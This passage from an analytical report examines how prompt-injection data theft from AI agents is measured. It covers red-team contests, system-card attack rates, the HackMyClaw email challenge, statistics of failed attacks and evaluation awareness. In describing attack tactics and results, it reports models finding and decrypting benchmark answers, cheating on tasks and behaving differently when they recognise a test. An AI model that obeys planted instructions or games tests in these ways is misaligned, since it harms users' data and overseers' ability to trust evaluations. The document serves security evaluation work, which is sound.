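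Most of these omissions make theft look easier than it would be on a live product. EchoLeak had to get past several of Microsoft's protections and worked only if the employee asked a suitable question, whereas an Arena participant only had to get past the model.

Simulation can also make theft look harder than it is, because a mock environment contains only the ways for data to leave that its designers thought of. A contest with a fixed list of mock tools would probably have missed the routes by which data left Copilot in EchoLeak and in at least one of the ReLeak attacks.

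A model may also behave differently when its surroundings are artificial. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in tool-use scenarios, 3.1% in web-page scenarios and 2.5% in coding scenarios, which the organisers built from real projects and records of real sessions. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the realism of the coding scenarios helped the models resist attacks, perhaps because the scenarios resembled material from safety training. But the harmful acts also differed between the types of scenario, so we can't tell how much of the difference in success rates was due to realism.

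Other researchers have tried to make their tests more realistic. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) criticises existing tests as often small, purely simulated or limited to a few kinds of input, and offers one in a setting close to real use. *IPI-proxy* (2026) presents a tool that alters live web pages on their way to the agent, instead of using saved copies. The tool is meant for companies testing their own browsing agents. Many existing tools send prompts directly to the model and never test how outside text reaches an agent with special permissions. The HackMyClaw challenge went further by using a live assistant, but it tested only one.

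### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios in these rounds included data theft, data destruction, system takeover and unwanted payments. Gray Swan's *Latest News* has no post up to August about the results, so the first round still has the fullest public account, although it tested models from 2025.

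The biggest round so far, IPI Black, took place in October and early November 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection put up $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the Arena's first pool. According to Reflection, participants attacked "production agent harnesses", meaning the software that runs a model as an agent in real products. Reflection calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind to date. It has a sponsor's interest in saying so, but real harnesses would include some of the safeguards that the first round left out. The environments were still simulated, so any successful attacks would again be level 1.

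Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that skilled participants in the company's first contest in 2024 could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Developers have made their models much more robust since then. Setting up an attack on an agent also takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it, though Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate could become competent without years of practice. His account supports the view that such attacks have become harder, but it also makes rounds difficult to compare, because a lower success rate could come from stronger models, harder scenarios or a shortage of good attackers.

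## What do developers and academic benchmarks measure, and why do their rates differ?

Developers mostly measure how often a model follows an instruction planted in the material it reads, using prepared scenarios. Their rates differ because the tests use attackers of different strength, run with different protections switched on, and count different events as a success. The rates can differ widely even for a single model. In four tests published in the second half of 2026, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77%, 19%, 27% and 33% of the time.

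The 3.77% is OpenAI's own figure, measured per query. The 19% comes from the test that Anthropic paid for and is measured per attempt. Gray Swan, the company behind the Arena, estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would work 27% of the time. The 33% comes from PromptArmor, a security company that tests models on long office tasks. All four figures may be right, but none is a rate for data theft alone, because each test mixes theft with other harms.

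### What the system cards report

A system card is the report on a model's tests and their results that a developer publishes with the model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The table gives the two cards' main figures for these models and for the older Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the first row is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The rate in the other rows is the share of all attempts or queries that succeeded. "Protections" means only protections against prompt injection.

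| Test | Protections | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark (coding, tools, computer use) | Off for Claude, on for Astra | 1.0% | 4.8% | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Not stated | – | – | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| Browser, 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios | Off | 2.64% | 2.09% | – | – |
| The same | On | 0% | 0% | – | – |
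| Computer use, 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios | Off | 0.07% | 0.18% | – | – |
| The same | On | 0.07% | 0.18% | – | – |
| Coding, 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, older attacker | Off | 9.26% | 2.68% | – | – |
| The same | On | 2.05% | 0.39% | – | – |
| Coding, the same scenarios, stronger attacker | Off | 56.87% | 90.93% | – | – |
| The same | On | 12.80% | 18.21% | – | – |

In Anthropic's tests, an attack succeeds if the model follows the planted instruction. Gray Swan's benchmark tests for harmful acts that are hard to undo, including data theft.

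Newer models have come out since. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* lists its rate as 10.0%, the same as Opus 5's. The rate is 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 4.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor labels these rates "k=5", which normally means that an attack gets five attempts. The margins of error are two to four points, so Carbon did better than Fable 5.2, but Astra's place between them is uncertain. All of these models did far better than the weakest of the 22, Grok 4.5, which had a rate of 91.4%.

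PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark has the highest attack success rates against every provider's leading models. The company built the attacks from ones its staff had discovered, and it sells security, so its rates probably exceed what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

The developers differ in how much they publish. When Anthropic released its system card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat presented the company as the only AI developer that published numbers. OpenAI added injection results to its GPT-5.6 card that summer, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier improvement in words, writing that training had "significantly boosted" Gemini's ability to ignore planted instructions. Readers can't compare that phrase with another company's percentage, so outside tests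 such as PromptArmor's matter more for Google's models.

Some of the highest resistance rates are for direct attacks, but a stranger who wants Anna's files has to use an indirect one. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means the indirect attacks succeeded hundreds of times as often.

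### A stronger attacker

Opus 5 failed in 2.68% of attempts against one attacker and 90.93% against another. Both tests used the same 40 coding scenarios and the same number of attempts.

Both attackers are versions of Shade, Gray Swan's program that learns to write better attacks through search, trial and error, and hints from people. Gray Swan trained the older version on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models. The stronger version trained for longer, learned from a wider range of attacks, and practised on the scenarios used in the final test.

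Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model", meaning that it gives the attacker more help than he would have in real life. A real attacker usually doesn't know the setup he is attacking, and each extra attempt makes it more likely that someone will notice him. The point about detection seems right, but the point about the setup is weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy the same coding agent and practise on it. He would still have to guess what his victim had asked it to do.

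The 90.93% is therefore too high as an estimate of the risk to an ordinary programmer. But it does show that the 2.68% was low because the attacker was weak, so anyone who took that figure in September to mean that Opus 5 was nearly immune in coding would have been wrong. Gray Swan has so far announced the stronger Shade only for coding, so the very low rates for computer use may also rise once a stronger attacker is used in those tests.

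Comparisons between kinds of work are unreliable for the same reason. In February, Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in coding but failed 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. In September, Fable 5.1 failed 57% of the time in coding but only 0.07% in computer use, so neither kind of work seems safer in itself.

Gray Swan's benchmark avoids some of this variation by using a fixed list of about 1,800 attacks, chosen from its competitions because they worked on several models. Each developer can run the same list and get comparable figures. But a model may resist every attack on the list and still be vulnerable to new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of them had found success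 rates near zero. Google's researchers similarly found that several basic defences for Gemini worked well against simple fixed attacks but less well against adaptive ones, SecurityBrief US reports.

### GPT-Red as trainer and examiner

OpenAI's main attacker is its GPT-Red model. During training, GPT-Red attacks the new model, which learns to resist the attacks while still completing the user's task. OpenAI then measures the result with automated tests built on GPT-Red.

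By this measure, the failure rate for indirect attacks fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Part of the difference may come from training, because a model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker's new prompts better than someone else's. For a separate test of jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help out of a model, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. OpenAI doesn't report this precaution in its account of the injection test. The two tests being compared also contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular. A threefold improvement on outsiders' attacks is still large for a single generation of models.

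OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models pass almost all of the cases in them. That makes sense, but readers can't compare many generations of models on the same test.

### The model alone or the whole product

Anthropic runs most of its tests twice, with and without "probes", which are automatic checks on the text a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut Opus 5's failure rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, though the model still failed at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. In the browser tests, Anthropic adds auto mode's check on outgoing actions to the probes, and together they stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

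"Safeguards on" can mean very different things from one year to the next. In an earlier browser test, described on a page about Anthropic's defences against prompt injection, Opus 4.5 failed 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards did almost nothing for that model, and a reader told only that they were on couldn't have known this.

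The filters meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 can make its ordinary users more vulnerable to attack, because they pass some requests to a weaker model. The filters look for misuse in computer security and biology, and when one triggers, an older model answers instead, usually Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All of the successful attacks came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

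The attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been the weaker ones, so the results don't show that the model itself is immune. The filter sent some requests to the older model instead, and a planted instruction to do something harmful on a computer is more likely to trigger a filter for computer misuse. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where the filter sent about 23% of runs to the older model, the failure rates were almost equal, at 0.06% for the older model and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

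In the browser test, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of the attempts, or roughly 120, and failed in about one in six. Fable 5.1 answered about 920 attempts itself and failed in eight, or just under 1%. The published 2.64% combines these rates, so it is a poor estimate for either model. It is the rate a user would face with the other protections off, but Anthropic says no such version of Claude Cowork, the product it tested, exists.

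Comparisons between companies have the same difficulty. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0% and Astra's was 8.5%. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on and Fable 5.1 without its injection probes, which should have favoured Astra, so Anthropic's lead on this list of attacks seems real. But PromptArmor found a slightly lower rate for Astra than for Opus 5 or Fable 5.2. Its margins of error are wide enough that Anthropic's models might be better on its test too, but the test would probably have detected a gap as large as the one Gray Swan found.

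### From one attempt to 200

The success rate for a single attempt doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed by trying repeatedly. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 reports that when the model operated a computer without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be:

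1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.00000000000000001

That is almost certain, and the attacker would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The measured rate is far lower because the scenarios vary in difficulty, with attacks succeeding almost at once in some and never in others.

The computer-use test in Anthropic's September card has 14 scenarios. The 78.6% rate without safeguards equals 11 out of 14, and the February rate with safeguards, 57.1% by the 200th attempt, equals eight out of 14. So three scenarios seem to have withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards, and the safeguards seem to have protected three more.

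An invented example reproduces both figures measured without safeguards. Suppose an attempt works 90% of the time in two scenarios, 7.7% of the time in nine, and never in the other three. The average over all 14 is 17.8%.

| Attempts | If every scenario had a 17.8% chance | In the invented mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| 200 | Over 99.99% | 78.6% |

Other mixes would also fit. An attacker who learns from failures would do better on later attempts, which pushes the rate up, so the differences between scenarios must be large enough to outweigh this improvement.

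Opus 4.5 had a similar curve in the Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time. The Decoder reports that the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Repetition therefore helped the attacker about as much as independence predicts over the first ten attempts, but much less later, when mostly the hard cases remained.

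Which of the two rates matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the 14 scenarios were typical of real users. A criminal who didn't care who the victims were could send one message to each of 200 people and, at the 17.8% rate, expect about 36 successes. A criminal who wanted one particular person's files could send that person 200 messages and have a 79% chance of at least one success. But if that person's way of working was like one of the three hard scenarios, the criminal would get nothing, however many messages he sent.

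Two models can rank differently depending on whether the measure is the share of attempts that failed or the share of scenarios with at least one failure. In the September computer-use test, Opus 5 failed five times in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 failed twice, in two scenarios. Opus 5 therefore did worse by share of attempts but better by share of scenarios. Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise.

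Gray Swan estimates the 15-attempt figure in its benchmark from a fixed list of attacks, so the figure probably describes someone who tries 15 ready-made attacks without revising them. An expert who studied each failure before the next attempt could do considerably better.

### Counting a theft

Few published rates are for data theft alone. OpenAI's card reports "data exfiltration" rates of 4.3% for Astra and 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these measure how often the models caused harm while trying to do office work with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The card describes no outsider planting text, so these cases are closer to the accidental leaks discussed earlier than to theft. Astra's 4.3% is about 20 times the rate at which GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against the model.

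One version of the same test gave the model instructions about when to ask the user for approval. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of leaking data fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra's went from 4.3% to 4.5%, so the instructions seem to have made no difference to its leaks. They did reduce Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions, from 6.8% to 4.3%, which suggests that a safeguard that works against one kind of harm may not work against data leaks.

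Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a stricter measure, in which an attack must extract sensitive information about the user and work across many different conversations that the attacker has not seen. Google points out that this is harder than getting a model to misbehave in some general way. Participants in the Arena could read the whole conversation first. But Google's automated attacker gets a numerical score for how close it came from the system it attacks, and a stranger writing to Anna would not.

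Tests can also differ in when they count an attack as successful. If an agent found the file and tried to send it but the transfer was blocked, a test of the model would usually record a success for the attacker as soon as the agent made the request, while a test of the product would record a failure. If the agent instead asked Anna whether to send the file, the result would depend on how the testers had simulated her.

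Two academic studies looked at data theft. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution* (June 2025), Alizadeh and colleagues built a fictitious banking agent and tested whether planted text could make it leak personal details it had seen while working. They used tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents. The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average over 16 tasks, and about 15% over a wider set of 48. Most of the models avoided leaking passwords even when an attack made them leak other personal data. Some defences reduced the rate to zero on the 16 tasks, but none of AgentDojo's built-in defences stopped every leak on the 48.

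The refusal to give up passwords shows that a model can protect some kinds of data much better than others. Other studies' averages over many kinds of data can therefore overstate the chance of stealing a bank password and understate the chance of stealing an address.

*The Framing Gap* (August 2026) found that rates of data theft fell as models became more capable. A deployed product also resisted the attacks, but the reason is unknown. It might have been the model, a filter or something about the test itself. The result is encouraging for the product's users, but other developers can't copy the defence without knowing what it was, and a later update could remove it without anyone outside the company noticing.

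The first result doesn't hold everywhere. Against the stronger Shade, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed in 19.47% of attempts, while the more capable Opus 5 failed in 90.93%. The Arena found only a weak link between capability and resistance. More capable models may be better at detecting an instruction that doesn't belong, but they are also better at carrying it out if they don't reject it.

### Taking delivery for granted

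Like the Arena, nearly all of these tests put the planted text where the agent is certain to read it. For its browser test, Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack. Its earlier browser test achieved the same effect by excluding from the calculation any attack the model never encountered.

This is reasonable if the aim is to study the model. If most of the messages went unread, a test would need many more runs to measure how the model reacts. But the resulting rate is only for the third of the seven links, given that the first two have held. In Anna's invented case, only 47.5% of planted messages were read. If the model obeyed 2.64% of those, as Fable 5.1 did in the browser without protections, it would obey about 1.3% of all planted messages. Fewer would succeed if the model sometimes failed to reach the file or send it.

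Tests that guarantee the agent sees the attack also don't measure one way in which a product might be safer. An agent that avoids suspicious pages, or opens only the messages it needs, would meet fewer attacks than one that reads everything. A good spam filter in the mail service would likewise keep some attacks from reaching the agent.

Prepared scenarios may also not resemble real work, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Mythos 5.2 seems to have recognised that it was being tested in 43% of Anthropic's alignment audits, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

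### The same model, a month or two later

Published attack success rates for the same model can change. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%.

The benchmark had changed in between. Gray Swan builds it from attacks used in its competitions, which tend to work best on the models the participants targeted. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic stopped reporting results for those models, which allowed it to use nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The September tests also let the misuse filters pass requests to older models. The July figure wasn't wrong, but comparing it with Fable 5.1's 1.0% would suggest that the rate had halved, when it had fallen by almost four-fifths on the same version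 of the test.

The Decoder's other figure, no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, has held up better. In September, no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded again, in 110 scenarios with auto mode on. With the protections off, attacks succeeded in seven of the 110. The testers had prepared these attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, as with the 720 attempts on Claude Code.

Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June card, gives rates in coding of 0.41% for Fable 5's generation, with 200 attempts per scenario, and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In September, Fable 5's rate in coding rose to 9.70% against the older of the two attackers. Anthropic attributes the September rate mostly to the misuse filter, which had sent 99% of the requests to Opus 4.8. That explains why Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, but its rate was also more than four times Opus 4.8's June rate, so the attacker or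 the scenarios had probably changed too.

Gray Swan also mistakenly labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning without the step-by-step reasoning a model can do before it acts. Reasoning had been on in those runs, and the September card corrects the label. Turning reasoning on or off can change the failure rate a great deal. Against the stronger coding attacker, Sonnet 5 failed in 19.47% of attempts with reasoning and 40.30% without it.

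Some of the improvement over 2026 is too large for changes in the tests to explain easily. In computer use, Opus 4.6 failed against 17.8% of single attack attempts in February. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.43% for that model, and Fable 5.1's rate was 0.07% in September. Even if a better attacker raised the September rate twentyfold, it would still be less than a tenth of the February rate.

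## What does a long run of failed attacks prove?

A long run of failures puts an upper limit on how often the same kind of attack works on the same agent. It is much weaker evidence about a better attacker or a different agent. The best-known example is HackMyClaw, a public challenge in 2026 in which more than 2,000 people emailed one man's AI assistant and nobody got the secret it held.

### The challenge

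In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval set up the open-source agent OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. He called the assistant Fiu and gave it an email address and a file of credentials. He then posted a challenge on the forum Hacker News, offering a prize to the first person to send him the file's contents.

The challenge's web page, hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), named the file and the model and roughly described the instructions protecting the file. Participants could try any trick that fitted in an email, in any language, but could not attack the server or flood the mailbox. They could use AI to write their emails, but Irarrázaval banned automated mass sending.

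The agent's only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions. These put the file off limits and told the agent never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out because of something in an email. The agent could send mail but was instructed not to without its owner's approval, so a thief had to get it to break two rules, one about the secret and one about replying. Irarrázaval, posting as cuchoi (2026), explained that he wanted to test the model's own resistance, not his skill at writing prompts. But his prompt named the file the attackers wanted, which few ordinary users would think to do, and he didn't run the agent without the prompt for comparison.

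Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. By June, when he published *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, he had spent over $500 running the model, and more than 2,000 people had sent over 6,000 emails without getting it to leak the secret.

Participants posed as administrators, invented emergencies and audits, and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. The crude attempts failed immediately. Irarrázaval thought fake support tickets and other requests that looked legitimate were more dangerous. He wrote that they "got closer", but didn't explain what he meant. An agent that opened the file and then declined to send it would be much more worrying than one that took longer to refuse.

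HackMyClaw tested more of the steps between a planted message and a stolen file than the Arena did. The mailbox was a real Gmail account, the agent had access to the file, and a reply would have reached the attacker. The agent also met all three of Willison's conditions, so the result counts against his 2025 claim that an attacker can "easily" trick any such agent.

### The rule of three

No successes in 6,000 attempts doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a complete run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

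(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 6,000 attempts the limit is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000. The table applies the same assumptions to several possible success rates.

| True success rate | Chance that 6,000 attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 more |
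|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.25% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 5% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 55% | 63% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 94% | 10% |

The limit is the highest success rate that fits the result reasonably well, not a best guess. The true rate could be far lower, or zero if no email could have worked. But if one in 10,000 emails succeeded, 6,000 straight failures would still happen more than half the time, and that rate would be worthwhile for a criminal who sends millions of emails.

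### Why 6,000 emails were not 6,000 tests

The rule requires every email to be a separate attempt with the same chance of success, and Irarrázaval's own accounts show that this wasn't so. Some of the emails weren't attacks, because people also wrote to congratulate Fiu when the challenge reached the top of Hacker News.

The agent also didn't read every attack properly. After a few hundred, it began skipping emails that looked like earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. A skipped attack is a real failure if the agent would also have skipped it in an ordinary inbox. But this agent had just seen hundreds of attacks, so an email that might otherwise have fooled it had little chance.

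Processing the mail in batches made this worse. When a batch began with obvious attacks, the agent became more suspicious of the emails after them. A commenter on Hacker News had predicted a win for the defence for this reason, and Irarrázaval agreed that it affected the exercise. He later changed the setup so that the agent read each email separately, in a fresh context. He doesn't say when, but he doesn't mention the change in his February account, so it may apply only to the last 2,000 or so emails.

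Around the 500th email, the agent wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". More than 90% of the emails were still to come, and if the note stayed in memory, it could have influenced how the agent read all of them.

The upper limit depends heavily on what counts as one attempt:

| What counts as one attempt | Number of attempts | 95% upper limit |
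|---|---|---|
| Each email | 6,000 | 0.05% per email |
| Each participant, with all their emails | 2,000 | 0.15% per participant |
| Each mail check in the first three days | At most 72 | At least 4% per check |

The second row makes sense if most people sent several versions of one idea. The third assumes the extreme case, that all the emails the agent read together succeeded or failed together. The agent checked its mail at most once an hour, so there were no more than 72 checks in those three days. The right figure is probably between the extremes, but calculating it would require a record of which emails the agent read and what else was in its context at the time.

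None of these corrections accounts for the agent's unusual wariness. Even if every email had been an independent attempt, the limit would apply only to an agent that expected an attack. Anna's assistant, which sees mostly invoices and meeting requests, might be easier to fool.

That wariness also made Fiu suspicious of friendly messages. When someone sent it a screenshot to congratulate it, Fiu replied that this could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. One commenter noticed in the public log that Fiu had started to classify almost all incoming mail as attacks, including messages it would earlier have taken for friendly greetings. An assistant that distrusts everyone is hard to steal data from but not very useful, and Irarrázaval published no figures on how well Fiu handled legitimate mail.

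### Casual attackers and patient ones

Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier than it was, and the challenge left him less worried. He still wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions, and Willison drew much the same conclusion.

The challenge is good evidence about casual attackers. Even if each participant counts as only one attempt, the result would be almost impossible if the success rate were one participant in 100. It also counts against the claim that an ordinary person can get a leading model to reveal its secrets with a clever email, because 2,000 people failed even though they knew which file to ask for.

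It is poor evidence about experts, because few of them may have taken part. Suppose, to use invented figures, that five of the 2,000 participants were experts and that each had a 20% chance of success. All five would fail about a third of the time:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If we know only that five experts failed, the 95% upper limit on an expert's chance of success is about 45%. The rule of three would give 60%, but it is inaccurate for such small samples. The other 1,995 failures don't lower this limit, since they came from people with different skills.

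Experts also had little reason to enter. The prize was at most $500 until 26 February, when a new sponsor raised it to $1,000, and most of the emails had arrived by then. By sending an email, participants agreed that Irarrázaval could publish its text, so someone with a new method that worked on a leading model would have risked making it public for a prize of at most $1,000.

Those who did enter learned very little from their failures. According to hackmyclaw, an unsuccessful email would get no reply and would only appear in a public log, without its text. Irarrázaval had at first wanted the agent to answer everyone, but this would have cost too much. Without replies, entrants could only guess whether the agent had skipped their email, read it and refused, or come close to obeying, unlike the Arena's participants.

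The challenge was realistic in that most real attackers would get no reply either. But some could do better by practising on their own copy of OpenClaw, or by writing to an assistant that answers its mail. Irarrázaval thinks an attacker who exchanges 20 emails with an agent is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once, but hardly anyone in his challenge had the chance to go back and forth with the agent.

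The result also covers only one model doing one kind of task. Opus 4.6 had a failure rate of 17.8% in Anthropic's computer-use test without safeguards, more than 350 times the 0.05% limit from HackMyClaw. Anthropic used a stronger attacker and a different task, so the gap doesn't mean the model was 350 times safer in Irarrázaval's mailbox. Irarrázaval suspects that smaller models would have done worse, and says he would test several if he ran the challenge again.

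In a later case, a skilled attacker succeeded soon after a long run of failures. None of the 720 attempts on Claude Code that Anthropic paid for succeeded, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. Counting only the 72 different scenarios would raise that limit to about 4%. Within weeks, Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that his attack on the same product worked 60–80% of the time in a small sample. The attack made the agent run an attacker's code, but he did not report stealing anyone's data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed.

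Rehberger's rate is consistent with the statistics because the upper limit of 0.4% applies only to attacks like those in the hired firm's collection, and his was not one of them. Such a limit always depends on how the testers chose their attacks. Anthropic could not have learned about an attack from outside the collection through more attempts from within it, however many were made.

### When the model recognises a test

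Fiu's note about a "security exercise" is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This awareness can make test results a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Opus 4.6 was already known for recognizing when it was being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much of this in early versions of the model that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and decrypted the answers.

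Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. In November 2026, cheema reported that Mythos 5.2 seemed to recognise a test in 43% of audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. To get these figures, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Only a score of 6 or more counts, which requires more than a passing suspicion: the awareness must appear to have affected a concrete choice.

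These figures come from alignment audits, which look for bad behaviour by the model itself, so the 43% for Mythos 5.2 may not hold for prompt injection tests. The share could be lower in a test built from ordinary office work, or higher in one where every document contains an attack. cheema also complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much knowing it is being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

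A model that suspects a test might be more careful in order to pass, or less careful because nobody will get hurt. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes both reactions, including models that comply more readily with harmful requests when the consequences seem unreal. In HackMyClaw, being less careful would have meant handing over the file. Fiu never did, so if its suspicion had any effect, it probably made the agent more careful.

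Two experiments from November 2026 suggest different conclusions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the finding holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could make the model look much better behaved than it is.

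Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Giving it the correct purpose and giving it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

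This may explain part of the disagreement, since peralice's added line mentioned behaviour as well as the fact of the test. It also matters for HackMyClaw, where thousands of people asked for the same file and the agent, Fiu, could easily guess the purpose. If guessing the purpose correctly helps a model behave well, it helped Fiu for most of the challenge. But neither experiment measured resistance to planted instructions, so there is no sound way to adjust the HackMyClaw result for this effect.

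*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends, among other remedies, making tests more like real use. HackMyClaw already had a real mailbox, real strangers and a working agent, but Fiu recognised the exercise from the number of attacks. It would not have had that clue if one hostile email had arrived among a week of ordinary mail.

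## What must a report contain so that others can check it?

A report on data theft through an agent should let someone else repeat the test. If the product has since changed, the report should at least let readers judge how far to trust the result. Ten facts are enough for this, and a tester who keeps notes can supply most of them with little extra work. The 6,000 emails that failed in Irarrázaval's test are hard to interpret without a log of which ones the agent read properly. Reports of successful attacks rarely include the failed attempts.

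### Why these flaws are hard to check

Someone who doubts a report about ordinary software can usually install the old version and try the attack, but the attempt often fails. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 published reports and found that they typically lacked about 30% of the key information, especially on how to set up the software and trigger the flaw. Eight security experts then tried to reproduce 150 flaws and succeeded with 42 (28%) using the reports alone. Extra help, such as combining several reports on one flaw or asking a language model to diagnose errors, raised the success rate to 78.7%.

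Findings about AI products are even harder to check, partly because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers can make some models repeatable by setting the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested models that sort security alerts. A small model gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts when rerun at temperature zero, but Gemini 4 with reasoning switched on was not repeatable even at that setting.

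A failed attempt to reproduce an attack therefore proves little by itself. Suppose an attack works on one run in five, and the vendor tries it three times. The chance that all three fail is:

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

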